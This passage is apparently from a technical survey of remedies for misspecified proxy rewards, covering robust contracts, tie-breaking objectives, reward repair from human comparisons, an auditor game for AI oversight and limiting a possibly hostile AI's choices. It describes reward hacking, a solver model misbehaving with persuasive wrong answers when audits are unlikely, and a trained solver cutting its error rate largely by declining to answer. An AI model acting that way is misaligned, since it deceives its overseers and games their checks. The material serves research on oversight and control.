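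The designer may not know everything the agent can do. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (Peng and Tang, 2024) studies a principal who knows some of the agent's actions and assumes the worst about the rest. It extends Gabriel Carroll's result that the best fixed contract pays the agent a constant share of output. Suppose the one known productive action produces an output of 1 and costs the agent 0.25. If the contract gives the agent half the output, the agent can earn 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 from that action. Any unknown action it prefers must earn it at least 0.25 after costs, so output is at least 0.5 and the principal keeps at least 0.25.

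Peng and Tang show that drawing the share at random raises the guarantee. In this example, the share varies between 0 and about 0.62, and the guarantee rises from 0.25 to about 0.38. This assumes that the set of unknown actions doesn't depend on the share drawn. A principal who knew that there were no other actions could pay just 0.25 and keep 0.75, so not knowing the agent's options reduces the guaranteed payoff by about half. Apart from a degenerate case, the guarantee is the same whether the agent breaks ties for or against the principal, because allowing for unknown actions already covers the harm that ties can do.

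Paying agents for joint success can guarantee a principal more than paying each agent for its own success. *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents* (Kambhampati, 2024) considers two agents who work separately, each with an unknown way to shirk. Suppose working always succeeds, at a cost of 0.25 to the agent, and each success is worth 1 to the principal. Paying each agent 0.5 for its own success guarantees the principal 0.25 per agent. Paying each agent 0.5 only if both succeed raises the guarantee to 0.375, because the principal pays less when the agents shirk.

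Kambhampati's calculation assumes that the agents settle on the equilibrium the principal prefers. Suppose shirking takes no effort and never succeeds. Under the team bonus, an agent whose partner shirks would lose 0.25 by working, so it is an equilibrium for both to shirk, and the principal then gets 0. Under individual pay, each agent would still work. A principal who fears the worst equilibrium should therefore reject this team bonus, although it is the better contract for a principal who fears only unknown actions.

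Contracts can also guard against the worst equilibrium. *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2025) studies contracts that give each agent a share of what the team produces. When the team's output is submodular, meaning that an agent adds less the more the others are already doing, an efficient algorithm finds a contract under which every coarse correlated equilibrium gives the principal at least a fixed fraction of the best result possible under any contract. The guarantee therefore covers agents that are still adjusting their behavior through no-regret learning.

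Narrowing the gap requires a more generous contract. *Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (2024) describes a principal who wants only one agent to work and pays only that agent. Other agents may take actions that cost them nothing, and these can make the chosen agent's work less worthwhile. When those free actions add little value, the remedy is to raise the chosen agent's share halfway to 1. A share of 0.4 becomes 0.7, so the principal keeps 0.3 of the output instead of 0.6. *Combinatorial Contract Design* (2025), a survey, notes that a guarantee covering every equilibrium makes the contract robust to which one the agents select. However, Dütting and colleagues note that for a somewhat broader class of teams, no contract can ensure a fixed fraction in every equilibrium, even when only pure equilibria are considered.

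### A secondary objective for near-ties

A designer with only a rough idea of what the proxy omits can turn that idea into a secondary objective. The agent maximises the proxy and uses the secondary objective only to choose among policies within the slack. This is called a lexicographic ordering.

In a small problem, the designer can solve the linear program for the best value B(ε) with the secondary objective in place of true welfare. In a large problem, the designer can add the secondary objective to the reward with a small weight w. The proxy return then falls short of its maximum by at most w times the range of the secondary return. The KL penalty in language-model training has a similar effect when its weight is small.

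The designer should set the slack for the whole task, not for each step. If an agent may choose an action up to 0.01 worse than the best one at every step, the total shortfall can reach 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 1 for γ = 0.99.

A wrong secondary objective can do only limited harm, because the agent still chooses among reward-equivalent policies. True welfare therefore stays between W(ε) and B(ε). But such an objective can make the agent pick the worst of these policies every time, even where chance or habit might have led it to a better one.

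A penalty on side effects helps when the proxy omits something the agent might damage, but works against the designer when the proxy omits something that needs the agent's effort. Suppose the designer asks the robot to leave everything as it found it, except where the proxy requires a change. If the proxy omits a vase in the hall, the penalty makes the robot go around it. Under the proxy [1, 1, 0], which omits the kitchen, the same penalty also penalizes cleaning the kitchen. The robot then cleans only the attic and bedroom, for a welfare of 2, which is the worst value at zero slack.

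More slack increases the effect of the secondary objective, whether that objective is good or bad. The recommender from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is an example. Its proxy rewards revenue and engagement, and the table gives true utility under three tie-breakers.

| Slack | Diversity plus well-being | Diversity only | Least use of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 | 14.14 |
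| 0.1 | 15.72 | 15.23 | 14.04 |
| 1 | 18.37 | 16.84 | 13.14 |

With a slack of 1, a tie-breaker that covers only half of what the proxy leaves out still recovers 2.7 of the 5.86 lost. A seemingly harmless tie-breaker that asks the system to use as little of people's attention as possible removes everything the proxy doesn't reward and produces exactly the worst value. The designer should therefore compute or estimate W(ε) before choosing the slack, because people get that value if the tie-breaker is wrong.

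### Correcting the proxy from comparisons

People who can't write down what the proxy omits may still recognise the better of two runs. Learning a whole reward from such comparisons takes many of them. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's proxy and learn only a correction to it. Each round of their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, has four steps:

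1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Pair runs of this policy with runs of a reference policy, such as an existing system or a simple rule.
3. Ask people which run in each pair is better.
4. Fit a correction, added to the original proxy, that agrees with all the answers so far.

Many corrections would fit the answers, so the method favours small ones. In pairs the proxy already ranks correctly, it keeps the correction near zero for both runs. In the other pairs, it does so only for the run people preferred, so most of the change lowers the score of the worse run. This suits proxies that overrate bad behaviour, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider the most common kind. The method favours small corrections less strongly over the rounds, in case the assumption is wrong.

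The method treats a tie in the proxy as an error if people prefer one of the runs. Suppose a robot trained on [1, 1, 0] skips the kitchen and the reference policy cleans it. People prefer the reference run, so the correction learns to penalise a dirty kitchen. But if the trained robot happens to clean the kitchen, nobody sees a bad run and the tie remains. The method therefore corrects only faults that have appeared in training, and a later training run could still produce others.

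Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that one variant's total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so average regret per round falls about tenfold when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. The proof assumes that a run's true return is a weighted sum of known features and that people choose the better run more reliably when the difference is larger. It also requires the method to switch to the pair of policies it is most uncertain about when comparing the usual pair would give too little information.

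The regret bound doesn't cover the version they tested, which never makes that switch because finding the most uncertain pair is intractable in complex tasks. By a different theorem, the trained policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing from round to round. That theorem assumes error-free answers based on how far each run departs from optimal choices, but in the experiments a program simulated answers that contained random errors and were based on total return.

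The tests used four environments from earlier studies of reward hacking: traffic, pandemic policy, glucose control and watering tomatoes. Over three training runs in each, the repaired rewards led to better policies than the reference policy and matched or beat every alternative that didn't use the true reward. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and penalising departure from the reference, as Laidlaw and colleagues do. After two rounds of corrections, repair did much better than the alternatives in every environment except traffic, where it tied with learning from scratch.

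A penalty for departing from the reference policy keeps the agent close to that policy, so the policy needs to be good. Repair uses the reference policy only for comparison, and it matched or beat the alternatives even when that policy was random. In glucose control, though, the true return eventually fell when training on the repaired reward ran longer than it had in the method.

### Paying an auditor

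Like the toll in Pigou's network, the remaining remedies change the agent's situation. One is to have a second agent check its work. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Princeton, models a solver that can answer honestly or gain a temptation payoff Ω (omega) by misbehaving, such as giving a persuasive wrong answer. An auditor decides whether to check. The solver earns r_A, or the lower amount r_M if an audit catches it misbehaving. The auditor gains r_catch for catching a fault and loses r_fp for a false alarm and r_audit for every check.

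If Ω is smaller than r_A − r_M and auditing is costly but worthwhile against a dishonest solver, neither side can settle on one action. When the solver always behaves, auditing is a waste. When nobody audits, misbehaving pays. The only equilibrium is mixed, with these probabilities:

- The solver behaves with probability (r_catch − r_audit)/(r_catch + r_fp).
- The auditor checks with probability Ω/(r_A − r_M).

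The solver's penalty does not appear in the first formula. With a harsher penalty, fewer audits are enough to make the solver indifferent, so the auditor checks less and the solver misbehaves as often as before. The table shows this effect for Ω = 0.5, r_audit = 0.2 and r_fp = 0.6.

| Penalty, r_A − r_M | Reward for a catch | Solver behaves | Auditor checks | Faults that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
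| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 1 | 3 | 78% | 50% | 11% |

Doubling the penalty makes things worse here because more faults escape. Rewarding the auditor more for each catch makes the solver behave more often. The equilibrium is also fragile because both sides are indifferent between their two actions, so neither has an incentive to keep to these exact probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues note that learning agents may not settle there, and therefore change the rewards during training to keep the pair near the outcome in which the solver behaves and the auditor rarely needs to act.

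The experiment used two copies of a small open coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor wrote a test meant to expose a bug or declined. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards. After each round of training, it scored the outcomes on held-out problems: 1 for a correct program that the auditor accepted, 0.5 for a fault the auditor caught, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a fault the auditor missed.

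Over 80 rounds, the share of wrong programs fell from 61.9 to 28.6 percent of all samples. It stayed near 60 percent with fixed rewards or no auditor, so the final share was 52 percent lower than with the best of these alternatives. On LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark, 57 percent of programs were wrong, compared with 84 percent under a fixed pass/fail reward, a 32 percent reduction.

Much of the second improvement came from declining to answer. The adaptively trained solver solved fewer LiveCodeBench problems overall than the one trained with the fixed reward, and it scored below even the untrained model on the designers' own scale. Each method had only one training run. The controller used ordinary program tests to judge correctness, so a faulty program that passed them would have counted as a success throughout.

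### Limiting what the agent decides

A designer may have no way to check individual decisions at all. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, analyse a designer who lets an AI choose which patients to treat, without knowing whether it wants to help or harm them. Treatment is worth 1 to a patient it helps and −1 to one it harms. The designer knows only what share of each patient group would benefit, and has two controls:

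- A treatment rate fixes how many patients in the group get treatment, leaving the AI to choose which.
- An input restriction limits how well the AI's data can distinguish patients who would benefit from those who would not.

Every way of filling the quota satisfies the designer's rule equally well, so this is another tie. Suppose 4/9 of a group would benefit from treatment, and the AI uses unrestricted data to choose which 4/9 of the group to treat. The payoff can range from 4/9, if it treats exactly the patients who would benefit, to −4/9, if it treats only patients who would be harmed.

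Lowering the treatment rate alone doesn't improve this trade-off. If the AI treats 2/9 of the group, the best-case and worst-case payoffs become 2/9 and −2/9. Fudenberg and Liang prove that, with unrestricted data, reducing the worst-case loss this way reduces the best-case gain by the same amount.

Restricting the AI's data improves the ratio of possible gain to possible loss. Suppose the AI can find patients who are certain to benefit, but its data can't identify any group of patients whose chance of benefiting is below one third. If it treats a sixth of the group, the best payoff is 1/6, when every treated patient benefits. In the worst case only a third of them benefit, so the payoff is 1/6 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −1/18. The possible gain is therefore three times the possible loss.

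| Design | Best payoff | Worst payoff | Unrecoverable loss | Best-worst gap | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI treats 4/9, all data | 0.444 | −0.444 | 0 | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| AI treats 1/6, restricted data | 0.167 | −0.056 | 0.278 | 0.222 | 0.5 |
| Nobody gets treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.444 | 0 | 0.444 |

Total loss counts only the worst case, and by that measure the designer should not use the AI. Fudenberg and Liang instead weight both the worst case and the best. With weights of 5/8 and 3/8, the three designs score −0.111, 0.028 and 0, so the restricted AI is worth using.

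The designer should restrict only one kind of evidence, depending on whether most patients in a group would benefit from treatment. If most would not, the safe default is to treat nobody, and the AI's job is to find exceptions. The designer should let the AI see strong evidence of benefit but limit evidence of harm, which a hostile AI would use to pick victims. If most would benefit, the default is to treat everyone, and the AI's job is to find patients to leave out. The designer should then allow strong evidence of harm and limit evidence of benefit.

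The AI is most useful where the default is nearly a coin toss. In Fudenberg and Liang's example with three age groups, their model implies these limits on how much weight a designer can put on the worst case and still want to use the AI:

| Age group | Share who would benefit | Highest weight on the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.56 |

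The designer needs only the groups' average benefit rates to apply the rule for choosing groups. Restricting the AI's inputs is harder, because the designer has to be sure that the AI can't extract more from its data than the limit allows, and a capable AI may combine harmless-looking facts into an accurate prediction. The model also covers only an AI that is wholly aligned or wholly hostile, and a single round of decisions from which the designer learns nothing.

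### Which part of the loss each option reduces

Few of these options reduce both parts of the total loss.

| Option | Unrecoverable loss | Best-worst gap |
|---|---|---|
| A margin for the intended behaviour | Falls if the added reward makes a better behaviour optimal | Closes if the margin exceeds the slack |
| A contract for the worst response | Often rises, because caution costs money or output | Falls |
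| A secondary objective | Unchanged at zero slack, and can fall as the slack grows | Closes only as far as the secondary objective matches true welfare |
| Repair from comparisons | Falls for faults that appear in training | Falls for the same faults, and others remain |
| A penalty for leaving a reference policy | Can rise, because it also discourages better policies | Falls if the reference policy is good |
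| A better-paid auditor | Falls if the solver misbehaves less often | Falls only for faults the auditor can recognise |
| Restricted discretion | Rises | Falls |

The split of the loss therefore matters more than its total when choosing a remedy. Under [1, 1, 0], a tie-breaker that favours clean rooms recovers the whole loss. Under [1, 1, −1], which has the same total loss, the same tie-breaker recovers nothing at zero slack and only 0.1 at a slack of 0.1. A household with the second proxy has to correct the reward for the kitchen.
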